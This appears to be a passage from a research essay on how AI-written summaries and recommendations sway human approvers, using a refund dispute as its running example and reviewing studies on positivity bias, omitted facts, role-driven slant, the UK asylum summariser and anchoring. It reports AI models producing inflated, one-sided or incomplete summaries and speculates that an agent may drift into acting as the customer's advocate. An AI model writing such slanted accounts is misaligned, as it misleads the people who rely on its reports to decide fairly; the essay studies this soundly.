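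Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, found that TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 hotels were more positive than the guests' reviews. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. Part of it may come from the method, since a single text can easily score near the top of the scale, while an average over about 107 reviews rarely will.

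Complaints are more personal than hotel reviews, so the life stories in *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) may be a closer match. The study had three small models summarize 154 interviews in which Americans described the chapters of their lives. The themes the models identified most often were resilience, family and personal growth. Three psychology students who already worked with the interviews read eight of them in full and judged the summaries. They repeatedly noticed that the models left out or played down painful events. The summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death.

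Subbiah and colleagues conclude that the models move toward an "overly positive framing" that doesn't match the speaker's experience. The prompt was about how the person finds meaning in life, which may have encouraged this. But one summary attributed a "hatred for white people" to a Black interviewee who had described having few positive interactions with them. The shifts in tone also varied somewhat with the speaker's race and gender, so two customers with the same complaint might get summaries that differ in warmth.

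A positive summary could help either the shop or the customer in a refund dispute. If the agent softens "water all over my kitchen every morning" to "some leaking", the complaint sounds less serious and the customer is worse off. But the customer benefits if the agent plays down the customer's earlier refunds. A shop therefore needs to know which party its summaries favor, which it can't tell from a label such as "positive".

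Alessa and colleagues also checked whether summaries overemphasized the start of the original. They split each original into thirds and counted a summary as biased if it resembled the first third clearly more than the middle third. This happened in 10.12% of cases. In a dispute, the customer usually tells their story first and the agent checks the record afterward, so a summary with this bias would give the leak and the promise more room than the search that found no promise. But the measure leaves out the final third, so it would miss a summary that neglected the middle but covered the end well.

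None of the 18 fixes they tried worked across the board. The results for one model, Llama 3 8B, on the product reviews show why:

| Fix | Summaries with changed sentiment | Summaries that overemphasize the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Tell the model to cover everything and keep the sentiment | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| Summarize each third separately and join the parts | 15.1% | 15.1% |
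| Shuffle the sentences of the original | 21.2% | 11.5% |
| Adjust the randomness of the model's word choice as it writes | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Make negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |

Every fix made the overemphasis on the start worse. The best fix for sentiment improved results by 0.9 percentage points, or nine summaries in 1,000, which could easily be chance. It made negative words less likely, which would be a bad idea in a refund queue, where the summary has to state facts that count against the customer. All the models in this experiment and in Subbiah and colleagues' study are out of date, and a current model may well follow an instruction about tone better than Llama 3 8B did.

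### What shoppers chose

Alessa and colleagues ran an experiment with 70 people to find out whether a change of tone affects choices. UC San Diego's announcement of the research, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, reports that customers are 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary than after reading the original review.

Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that participants chose the product 83.7% of the time after reading the summary and 52.3% of the time after reading the original. That is a difference of 31.4 percentage points, or a 60% relative increase. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the product after reading the summary.

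The experiment used only summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, as Alessa and colleagues explained to their reviewers. Across the four earlier models, this happened to about 4% of product reviews. If all other summaries had no effect, purchases across all the reviews would rise by about 1.3 points (4% of 31.4). Summaries that made good reviews sound worse could cancel out that increase. The experiment therefore shows what a badly distorted summary can do, but the announcement's opening line reads as if the result applied to summaries in general.

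ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes the task as a choice between two makers of the same household item, such as an electric kettle. If that's right, 52.3% is about the 50% expected by chance, and the experiment measured which maker's product people preferred, not whether they wanted to buy one.

The statistical evidence is also a little weaker than it looks. The reported chi-squared value, which measures how far a result is from chance, implies roughly ten choices per person. The usual test treats each choice as if a different person had made it, which exaggerates the certainty. A gap of 31 points would probably still be significant under a stricter test. It's less certain that tone alone caused the gap, because a summary is shorter than the original and may omit some of its complaints.

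How shoppers choose a kettle is only indirect evidence of how approvers decide on refunds. Shoppers can follow their own taste, whereas an approver has to apply a policy, and in the coffee-machine case the right decision is to refuse. The approver is also spending the company's money, may have to justify the decision, and reads enough summaries to learn how the agent writes. These differences could make wording matter less to approvers.

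But an approver with a long queue may read less carefully than a paid participant in an experiment. Alessa suggested in the university's announcement that the impact could be much more extreme when the stakes are high, though the experiment didn't test this. The earlier hypothetical example assumed a 30-point gap between sympathetic and plain summaries. The experiment's 31-point gap is close to that by coincidence and doesn't make the assumption more reliable.

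Emotional language barely affected the models that Chun and Elkins tested, but it might still sway a person who reads it in an agent's summary.

### When the facts are on the same page

An experiment on search engines suggests that slanted wording can do harm even when the approver can see the record below the summary. It was preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to their hypotheses in advance. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. About four in five participants also saw an AI summary of roughly 100 words that stressed only the benefits or only the harms. All the information in the summary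 was already in the results.

On a six-point scale, the summaries about benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favorable than no summary did, and the summaries about harms made them 0.40 points less favorable. Both effects are small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The effects on people's intentions were less consistent. The summaries about harms reduced intentions to drink raw milk, eat the sweeteners and so on by 0.35 points, and moved views on regulation by 0.34. The summaries about benefits had no detectable effect on either. The difference between the two kinds of summary wasn't statistically significant, so these results don't show that warnings work better than praise.

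Xu and colleagues found that a summary affected attitudes more when it was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle. They found no detectable difference for intentions or views about regulation. This gives some support to the idea that order matters, although they moved the whole summary and did not reorder the sentences inside it.

People who trusted AI more were generally easier to sway, and summaries about benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic. An experienced approver may be harder to sway because they know the refund policy well. But if the agent's summaries are usually accurate, the approver may also come to trust them more than most of these participants trusted AI.

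The participants couldn't click on the results and had no decision to make. The summaries also left out one side entirely, so the experiment combines slanted emphasis with omission. Still, people's attitudes changed even though the omitted side appeared elsewhere on the same page.

### How a patient's chart affects treatment

Doctors often have to treat a patient from a colleague's notes, much as an approver decides about a customer whom only the agent has talked to. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* (2018) describes an experiment in which Anna Goddu, Mary Catherine Beach and colleagues gave medical students and residents (doctors still in training) one of two notes about a hypothetical 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain. The notes contained the same medical information, but one used neutral language and the other language that reflected badly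 on him.

The neutral note described the patient as "in obvious distress", while the negative one used the phrase "appears to be in distress". According to the neutral note, his medication at home hadn't relieved the pain. The negative note referred to "narcotic medications he says he has already taken".

The 413 participants rated their attitudes toward the patient on a scale from 7 to 35. The average was 25.1 after the neutral note and 20.3 after the negative one. The residents also chose a treatment, scored from 2 to 7, with higher scores for stronger pain relief. Their choices averaged 5.3 after the neutral note and 4.7 after the negative one. Even participants who recognized the language as stigmatizing were more likely to treat the pain less aggressively, which suggests that companies may not solve the problem by teaching approvers to spot slanted wording.

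The phrase "he says he has already taken" also complicates the advice for refund summaries. "Says" is accurate when the agent can't check a claim, and it makes the plain summary of the coffee-machine dispute fair. In the patient's note, however, it suggested that he might be lying, possibly because a single "he says" stands out in a text that states everything else as fact. If an agent gave the source of every claim, including the company's own ("our records show no promise"), the summary would probably sound less suspicious of the customer.

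The two notes differed in about 20 ways, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Some differences were in content rather than wording. Only the negative note mentioned that the patient had been outside a McDonald's with friends and that his girlfriend had asked for a bus token. Like the coffee-machine customer's new baby, these details are irrelevant to the decision. The negative language came from real medical records, but a typical note would contain less of it. All the participants came from one medical center, and 54% of those invited took part.

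Changing a single term can also affect a decision. *Words Matter*, a training workshop for health professionals (not the Johns Hopkins article of the same title), cites an experiment in which mental health professionals read about a patient. They were more likely to recommend punitive measures if the text called the patient a "substance abuser" instead of using a milder term. A phrase like "serial refunder" might have a similar effect on an approver.

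### Which effects reach the decision

The evidence is strongest for loaded labels, because changing a label changed what professionals recommended for another person. The note that led medical residents to give weaker pain relief included verbs that cast doubt on a claim, but the experiment didn't test those verbs separately. A more positive tone changed which product shoppers chose. The evidence on the order of information covers only attitudes, and none of these experiments tested whether it matters who is the subject of a sentence.

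Only the two medical experiments here studied professionals making choices about someone else, and in both, unfavorable wording made the professionals harsher. For refund reviews, there is therefore better evidence that a suspicious summary leads to wrong denials than that a sympathetic one leads to wrong approvals. The evidence for wrong approvals comes from shoppers choosing between products.

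## What a summary leaves out

A summary with a neutral tone can still mislead if it omits the fact that should decide the case. In the coffee-machine dispute, an agent could write: "Customer requests a $240 refund on day 41; the return window is 30 days. Customer says the machine leaked from the first week. Customer contacted us on day 12." All of this is true, but the summary omits that the customer's day-12 email was about a missing part. Because the policy makes an exception for customers who report a fault within 30 days, the approver will probably assume that the email reported the leak and see it as settling the case in the customer's favor, when it counts against them.

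An omission is harder for an approver to catch than a false statement. If the summary wrongly says that staff promised an extension, the approver can search the file for the promise. But readers can't see an omission unless they already know what should be there, as Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*.

An experienced approver might notice if a summary doesn't say when the customer first reported the fault, because that date matters under the shop's policy. But nothing would prompt the approver to ask about two earlier goodwill refunds. The sentence about day 12 is more dangerous than leaving out the report date, because it appears to supply that date.

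Omission can also hurt the customer. Suppose the day-12 email did report the leak, so the customer qualifies for the exception. The agent overlooks the email and writes: "Customer requests $240 refund on day 41; window is 30 days. Says machine leaked from first week and staff promised an extension. No promise on file. Two goodwill refunds this year. Warranty repair available." The approver wrongly denies the refund.

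If a summary leaves out an email that supports the customer's claim and the reviewer wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may complain and quote the email, which gives the company a chance to discover the mistake. Hardly anyone complains about receiving a refund they weren't owed. A company that learns about bad summaries only from complaints will tend to conclude that they are too harsh, even if most of the bad ones are too generous.

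### Counting the missing facts

*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) defines the favorability bias score as the share of favorable facts that a summary includes minus the share of unfavorable facts it includes. If a summary includes four of the five facts in the record that favor the customer and two of the five that don't, the score is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. This means a favorable fact was 40 percentage points more likely to be included than an unfavorable one.

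The score gives every fact equal weight, which is a serious weakness in refund disputes. In the reversed case, three facts favor the customer (the reported leak, the reported promise and the day-12 email) and three count against them (the missed window, the lack of any recorded promise and the goodwill refunds). The table shows the effect of three different omissions.

| What the summary omits | Score | Likely decision |
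|---|---|---|
| The day-12 email | 0.67 − 1 = −0.33 | Wrong denial |
| The goodwill refunds | 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 | Correct approval |
| Both | 0.67 − 0.67 = 0 | Wrong denial |

The summary with the perfect score still leads to the wrong decision, because the email decides the case and the goodwill refunds don't.

It can also be hard to say whether a summary includes a fact. "Customer contacted us on day 12" mentions the email but leaves out its subject. Someone scoring the summary could reasonably count the email as included or as missing, but counting it as included would hide the omission.

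### Summaries for judges and lawyers

Cho and colleagues used the score to test whether a model's assigned role changes which facts it includes. Their sample was 200 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half from criminal law and half from private law, which covers disputes between people or companies. Two models, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, summarized each judgment four times, once with no role and once in each of three roles. The roles were judge, prosecutor and defense attorney in criminal cases, and judge, plaintiff's attorney and attorney for the respondent (the party being sued) in private cases.

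Under their prompts, the judge had to be impartial and the prosecutor had to consider evidence on both sides, as Swiss law requires. The attorneys had to support their clients and rebut likely counterarguments.

To score the summaries, a model first extracted the relevant facts and the steps in the court's reasoning from each judgment. A model then labeled each item as favorable, unfavorable or neutral for the defendant in criminal cases and the plaintiff in private ones, and checked whether each summary conveyed the item in any wording. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model provided separate sets of scores. For comparison, Cho and colleagues also scored summaries that legal experts had written for the blog Swissblawg.

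A positive score means that the summary favored the defendant or the plaintiff:

| Role | Facts (GPT-4o / DeepSeek) | Reasoning (GPT-4o / DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal: no role | 0.047 / 0.048 | −0.044 / −0.061 |
| Criminal: judge | 0.026 / 0.030 | −0.071 / −0.097 |
| Criminal: prosecutor | 0.001 / 0.019 | −0.093 / −0.105 |
| Criminal: defense attorney | 0.012 / 0.041 | −0.025 / −0.036 |
| Criminal: Swissblawg | 0.012 / 0.041 | −0.037 / −0.062 |
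| Private: no role | 0.032 / −0.040 | −0.110 / −0.094 |
| Private: judge | 0.021 / 0.013 | −0.067 / −0.067 |
| Private: plaintiff's attorney | 0.022 / −0.019 | −0.035 / −0.049 |
| Private: respondent's attorney | 0.006 / −0.044 | −0.041 / −0.025 |
| Private: Swissblawg | 0.001 / −0.046 | −0.014 / −0.031 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the summaries favor the assigned role even when the prompt asks for balance, but the scores for facts barely support this. The defense attorney's summaries favored the defendant only one or two percentage points more than the prosecutor's did, which is less than the spread around these averages. Summaries with no assigned role favored the defendant more than the defense attorney's did, and the defense attorney's scores were identical to those of the human experts, who had no client. In private law, the GPT-4o and DeepSeek results differed on which side the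 summaries favored in four of the five rows.

The pattern is clearer in the court's reasoning. In criminal cases, the prosecutor's summaries scored about seven points lower than the defense attorney's, so the request for balance may not have been enough there. All the reasoning scores are negative, probably because a good summary of a judgment explains why the winner won, and the prosecution won 57% of the criminal cases and the respondent won 64% of the private ones.

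The attorneys' summaries also included fewer facts overall than those of the judge or the model with no role, but they weren't short. As a defense attorney, o1 wrote 670 words on average, compared with 337 when it had no role. An approver could easily mistake a long summary for a thorough one.

Human readers saw a much larger slant than the scores showed. Three people with Swiss legal training reviewed summaries of ten cases. In the criminal cases, they judged all of o1's defense summaries favorable to the defense, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. Only five of the ten cases were criminal and the reviewers agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the gap is large, which suggests that a summary can be obviously partisan even when it includes facts from both sides at nearly the same rate. The slant may come from the arguments and the wording.

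Cho and colleagues worry that models will infer a role from earlier conversation and write to suit it, but they didn't test this. It could easily happen to a refund agent that has spent twenty messages helping a customer, even if nobody told it to act as the customer's attorney. Their source material was court judgments, which are easier to summarize fairly than refund disputes because a judgment contains only facts the court has accepted, and the court has already decided who is right. Both o1 and Llama 3.3 are also old models by now.

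### What goes missing from a conversation

Conversations are harder to summarize than judgments because the important facts are scattered among different speakers. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, sorted the errors that result into ten types. They had Llama 3.3 70B summarize 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant, and trained annotators marked the errors. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, studied omission on a larger scale, with five models and 50 debates from the European Parliament. Together, the two studies suggest several ways in which a refund summary could be incomplete:

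- It skips a whole message. This happened in 29.7% of the summaries in DIAL-SUMMER, most often with messages from the middle of the conversation. In a refund dispute, the middle may be where the agent says it can't find the promise.
- It mentions a message but loses a detail, like the subject of the day-12 email. Ramnath and colleagues found at least one missing detail in 73.4% of summaries. They call this standard extremely harsh, since a summary has to leave things out.
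- It omits who said something, as "the machine leaked" does. Ramnath and colleagues call this viewpoint distortion and found it in 20.8% of summaries.
- It ignores a participant. Two small models, Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, left out many of the politicians who spoke in the middle of a debate. A refund summary could likewise ignore a courier's delivery note or an earlier exchange with a member of staff.
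- It represents some groups less fully than others. In Cunningham and colleagues' study, speakers of languages with less text online fared worse. Several models, including both of Anthropic's, also included more of what left-of-center politicians had said.

Viewpoint distortion often appeared at the start of a summary. This is because people tend to begin by explaining why they need help, and the model repeated the explanation as fact. Customers begin complaints the same way. Ramnath and colleagues consider the error acceptable in casual settings but a problem when, for example, a bank's client talks to a customer service agent.

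The conversations in DIAL-SUMMER were mostly everyday chats with no decision at the end, so these percentages don't show how often a refund summary lacks something important. Ramnath and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as necessary depends on the reader. A refund policy makes it easier to judge what is necessary because it specifies some of the facts the approver needs.

Translation may explain some of the gaps in the parliamentary summaries. Speakers of less common languages fared worse even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, which may already have lost information. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish omitting a speaker from misrepresenting what the speaker said, and found that the differences between parties came mainly from omission. Checking only for false statements would therefore miss most of that bias.

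Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't reduce the effect of speaking order. It also made the summaries by GPT-5, which had the weakest order effect, represent speakers less accurately overall. A three-step procedure reduced the effect in all five models. The model summarized each speech separately under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position and arguments, then combined the material under each heading, and then wrote the full summary. Without the second step, the procedure did little to help mid-debate speakers when Phi-4 or Gemma 3 wrote the summary.

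An agent could similarly take separate notes on each part of a refund record, such as the day-12 email, the delivery data and the customer's messages, before writing anything for the approver. How the record is divided probably matters, because cutting product reviews into thirds made the emphasis on the start worse in the experiment by Alessa and colleagues.

Common automatic measures of summary quality are bad at detecting omissions. Cunningham and colleagues demonstrate this with an invented debate about office spending, in which John wants doughnuts, Paul objects and Ringo prefers pastries. BERTScore, a standard measure that compares the meaning of a summary with that of its source, gave 0.79 to a faithful summary, 0.71 to one that left out Ringo and 0.62 to one that covered everybody in different words. The summary that omitted a speaker therefore scored higher than the one that reworded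 what everybody said. When Cunningham and colleagues scored each speaker separately and averaged the results, the reworded summary scored higher, at 0.56 compared with 0.51 for the one without Ringo.

### A summarizer in the British asylum system

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses AI summaries in asylum decisions, which matter far more than refunds. Officials decide claims using interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more, and the Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses a transcript into a short document for them.

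The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of AI summaries that ran in two eight-week phases in 2024. Officials who had the summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review transcripts than a comparison group. Specialists read every summary before anyone used it and removed 9% of them for being inaccurate or missing information.

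In a survey with 26 responses, about six users (23%) weren't fully confident in the summaries, and only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information. Some users complained that the summaries lacked references to where information appeared in the transcript, and a few said they had saved little time as a result. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot simple, although links to the transcript would have made omissions easier to investigate.

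The Home Office concluded that the tool didn't affect the quality of decisions. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions, and similar proportions passed with and without the tool. None of the 11 officials interviewed about the tool thought a summary had influenced them.

This doesn't settle whether the summaries changed decisions. The evaluation doesn't report how many decisions the reviewers checked, and the Home Office says the pilot was too small to test fully for differences in outcome between groups of claimants. The specialists had also removed the summaries most likely to cause harm and approved the rest, so the pilot couldn't show what happens when a decision-maker receives a summary with an important fact missing.

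Official statements from 2026 conflict about whether the tool is in use. In a written answer to Parliament dated April 28, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris said that it had become operational on April 27. In another answer with the same date, he said that it was "not yet fully operational". The second answer followed up on a question from March, so officials may have drafted it earlier.

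All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which draws on ministers' letters and freedom of information responses. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes an October statement in which the Home Office said that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use AI tools only to help them navigate interview records and policy information. The Home Office also said it had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

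The Home Office's checks since the rollout are less reassuring than the pilot. Specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July, and 22% failed. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 30 of the 56 summaries that went to a second review failed there too, or 15% of the whole sample. The specialists checked only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases, so almost every summary now reaches an official without the expert review that every summary had in the pilot.

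These failure rates aren't directly comparable with the pilot's 9%, because the test has changed. Specialists now fail a summary if it isn't useful for getting oriented in the case or if it scores badly for factual consistency. Illingworth found that the marking form also has a relevance score, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a bad score there can't make a summary fail. A summary could therefore omit the main reason someone fears returning home and still pass if the specialist found it useful and consistent. The share of summaries with important omissions could be higher or lower than the failure rate.

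Caseworkers can report problems to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. This is weak evidence that the summaries are good, since a caseworker who doesn't notice an omission can't report it. The claimant would be most likely to notice one, but the Home Office doesn't tell claimants that it has used AI, and they don't see the summary. Customers waiting for a refund usually aren't told about the AI and don't see the summary either.

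Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) argues that a decision-maker who relies on an incomplete summary may fail to consider material evidence, and that one who relies on an inaccurate summary may base the decision on an error of fact. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the opinion also objects that no safeguard requires caseworkers to compare the summary with its source and that claimants can't correct mistakes. The opinion is the view of lawyers working for an organization that campaigns against the tools, not a court ruling.

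The government responds that officials must read all the evidence before deciding. If they do, an omission in the summary should matter much less. Illingworth doubts that this fits with the claimed benefit, because the 23 minutes saved came from time spent on the transcript. The requirement and the time saving are partly compatible, since one purpose of the tool is to refresh an official's memory of a case, and someone who already knows what a transcript is about can read it faster. But some of the saving may well come from skimming. Refund approvers have even less protection against omissions if their company doesn't require them to open the record.

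### When people know they have only one side

The asylum officials didn't feel influenced by the summaries, but people are poor judges of how much partial information affects them. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky tested this in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (1996) with students who knew they were missing half of the argument.

In the first experiment, 137 students read about six legal disputes. Some read both sides' arguments and voted as jurors. The others read background information, sometimes with one side's arguments, and estimated how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. For each dispute, the instructions reminded these students that the jurors had more information.

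Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, compared with 9.5 among those who read only the defendant's arguments. The jurors predicted 11.3. When actors presented longer arguments on video to 203 other students, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from 2.8 votes to 4.9.

The students with one side were also more confident. Brenner and colleagues asked each student for a range that the student was 90% sure contained the true number of votes. In the first experiment, the range averaged 10.4 votes wide for those with one side and 11.1 for those with both. The difference is small, but the students with less information should have been less sure. A one-sided story contains fewer contradictions, which probably makes it feel more certain. An approver's confidence is therefore a poor sign that the summary was complete.

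The bias was greatest when both sides had strong arguments and smallest when the jury was nearly unanimous. If this carries over to refunds, omissions will do the most damage in close cases, which are often the ones a company wants a person to review.

Asking people about the side they hadn't seen made their predictions much less one-sided. In the last experiment, 149 students again saw one side of each case, and half of them first rated whether the other side's arguments were likely to be weaker or stronger. The predictions of students who saw the plaintiff's side and those who saw the defendant's differed by 7.1 votes without this question and by 2.7 with it. The students rated the missing side as only slightly weaker on average, so Brenner and colleagues think the main problem was that people didn't consider it unless prompted.

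This result is hard to apply to approvers because their task is different. The students predicted other people's votes and had no policy to follow. More importantly, they were missing only arguments, which were fairly easy to guess because the background information contained every fact in the case. Asking an approver to imagine the company's side might remind them that the promise is unverified, but it won't reveal that the day-12 email was about a missing part.

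Including a little of the opposing case may not help much either. In four experiments by McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), hearing a weak case for one side of a dispute often made people more confident that the other side was right. A summary whose only point against the coffee-machine refund was "the request is slightly late" could therefore be more persuasive than one with no objections, because it would look as if the agent had searched for problems and found only a small one.

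## How a recommended decision changes approval

Some approval screens also show the agent's recommendation. The plain summary of the coffee-machine dispute, which includes all six facts, could have one more line that reads "Recommendation: approve as a one-time exception." The refund would still be wrong under the shop's policy, but the added line would probably lead some approvers to grant it.

Approvers might have a sensible reason to follow the agent's recommendation. The agent has read the full record and they haven't, so its advice could reflect something missing from the summary. To measure the effect of the recommendation alone, researchers need participants who already know the information behind it.

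Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a similar situation in Kentucky's courts, using about 131,000 decisions on bail, the conditions under which someone leaves jail after an arrest. A court officer described each case to a judge by phone and could mention a risk level (low, moderate or high) from a scored checklist. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money from anyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

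After the law changed, lenient bail rose by about 50% in cases that got the recommendation, relative to high-risk cases, which didn't. Part of that rise came from the law also requiring judges to use the risk level, which they had been using in only about 80% of cases. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient bail by 30% to 40% in cases near the cutoff between moderate and high risk. For example, if judges had been lenient in 20 of every 100 such cases, the recommendation would raise that to between 26 and 28.

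This is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions by itself. However, the recommendation came from the state legislature, and judges may have taken it as a statement of what the state wanted. An AI agent has less authority, but if an employer has set one up to recommend refunds freely, staff could similarly infer that the employer wants refunds approved.

### Anchoring, confirming and overriding

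A recommendation can affect approvers in at least three ways. They may start from it when judging the case, put their effort into confirming it, and feel that a refusal would be an override that needs a reason.

People who start from a given figure tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI's figure influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier one, and its influence grew under time pressure. A common measure of this influence is:

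Weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment)

Suppose an approver would have offered a $60 credit for the coffee machine, the agent recommends the full $240, and the approver settles on $150. The approver has moved $90 of the $180 between the first two figures, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Moving halfway toward advice is generally reasonable if the advice is well-meant and independent, but the agent's figure isn't independent of the customer, who asked for $240. An approver who sees the recommendation first may also never think of $60, and so have no figure of their own to compare it with.

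The AI improved the pathologists' performance overall. Its wrong advice led them to reverse correct judgments at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at how much evidence people want before they say yes. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy was similar in all the groups, but the kinds of mistakes differed. To show this, Benk and Miller used two measures from signal detection theory:

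Sensitivity: d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

Criterion: c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

In a refund queue, the hit rate would be the share of deserved refunds that the approver grants, and the false-alarm rate would be the share of undeserved refunds that they grant. Z converts each rate into a position on the bell curve. Sensitivity is how well the approver tells deserved requests from undeserved ones, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before approving.

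A recommendation alone lowered the criterion by 0.19 compared with working alone, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation made no detectable difference. For example, a strict approver with a sensitivity of 1 and the experiment's baseline criterion of 1.16 would grant 25% of deserved refunds and 5% of undeserved ones. Lowering the criterion by 0.34 would raise those figures to 37% and 9%, without making the approver any better at telling the requests apart.

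People given a recommendation took 28.9 seconds per puzzle, compared with 48.5 seconds for those who explored the evidence without one. Knowing more about the task didn't prevent the shift. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible, but that is too broad a conclusion because the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles.

People also seem to check less when a machine has made a recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research from 1999 in which flight crews cross-checked less when automation was present. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment in which mental health professionals and students were more likely to accept an AI's recommendation if it matched the diagnosis they had already made. In a refund queue, a sympathetic summary could incline the approver toward a refund, and the recommendation would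 then seem to confirm the approver's own view, even though both came from the same agent.

Refusing can also carry a personal risk. In the mathematical model that McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) present in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, people pay an extra price for a mistake if they made it against a recommendation. Applied to an agent that recommends a refund, the model has the approver grant it whenever the chance that it is undeserved is no higher than:

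(D + E) ÷ (A + D + E)

Here A is the cost of a wrong approval, D is the cost of a wrong denial, and E is the extra personal cost of a wrong denial when the agent recommended approval. Suppose A and D are both $240. With no recommendation, E is zero and the cutoff is 50%. If wrongly overruling the agent would feel as bad as losing another $240, the cutoff rises to 67%. An approver who sees a 60% chance that the refund is undeserved would deny it without a recommendation but approve it if the agent recommended approval, even though their estimate is the same in both cases.

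Albright thinks recommendations influenced judges in Kentucky because a judge who followed one could share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. Refund approvers may have a more one-sided incentive, because complaints come mostly from refused customers, and the file will show that the approver overruled the agent. Requiring a reason only when the approver disagrees makes this worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a documented reason for agreement too.

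### Emergency doctors with and without a recommendation

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, compared a summary with a summary plus advice. Thirty-five medical providers, mostly surgeons and emergency physicians, worked through 12 simulated cases of injured children under a time limit. For each child, they decided whether a blood transfusion was necessary and whether a neurosurgical intervention was.

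The providers had no AI support in three cases. In another three, a screen gathered the patient's information as a narrator described the case. In the remaining six, the screen also showed risk predictions and a recommendation on each treatment after the narrator finished. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

Across 816 decisions, the odds of a correct one were 1.80 times as high with information and a recommendation as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone had no detectable effect, with an odds ratio of 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98). These results don't establish that the recommendation itself helped. The relevant comparison for an approval screen is between information with a recommendation and information alone, and that difference wasn't statistically significant (odds ratio 1.44, 0.96 to 2.14).

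Chance or easier cases may explain part of the recommendations' apparent benefit. Among answers that providers settled on while the narrator was still talking, before any recommendation appeared, 64% were correct in the cases with recommendations and 55% in those with information only. The recommendations can't have improved those answers. These figures exclude answers that providers later changed, but they changed only 11% of answers in the whole experiment.

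In 134 of the 408 decisions that were supposed to include a recommendation, the providers finished the case before the recommendation appeared. This happened in 103 of the 306 decisions where the recommendation would have been correct and 31 of the 102 where it would have been wrong. In the remaining decisions, the providers were right in 132 of 203 (65%) when the recommendation was correct and 36 of 71 (51%) when it was wrong.

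Bad advice may not explain that 14-point gap, because the wrong recommendations all concerned borderline treatment decisions, which were harder anyway. Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant effect of whether the recommendation was correct (p = 0.47). But their test included decisions that providers had finished before the recommendation appeared, which would make any real effect look smaller.

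Most providers who saw a wrong recommendation had already chosen an answer. They changed only two of the 31 answers that were correct when the wrong advice appeared. When providers saw wrong advice before answering, six of their 12 answers were wrong. These numbers are very small, but advice plausibly matters more to someone who hasn't decided. A refund approver who opens a request and finds a recommendation already there hasn't decided yet, so the experiment may understate how much advice affects approvers.

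Afterward, 18 participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. Some feared legal trouble if they went against the AI, and a surgical resident thought doing so might be harder for junior doctors. Few had similar worries about the information display, which the same resident expected to be "pretty objective". If approvers think this way, they may question the agent's recommendation but accept a summary that omits the deciding fact.

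### Two suggested answers, or a set of smaller questions

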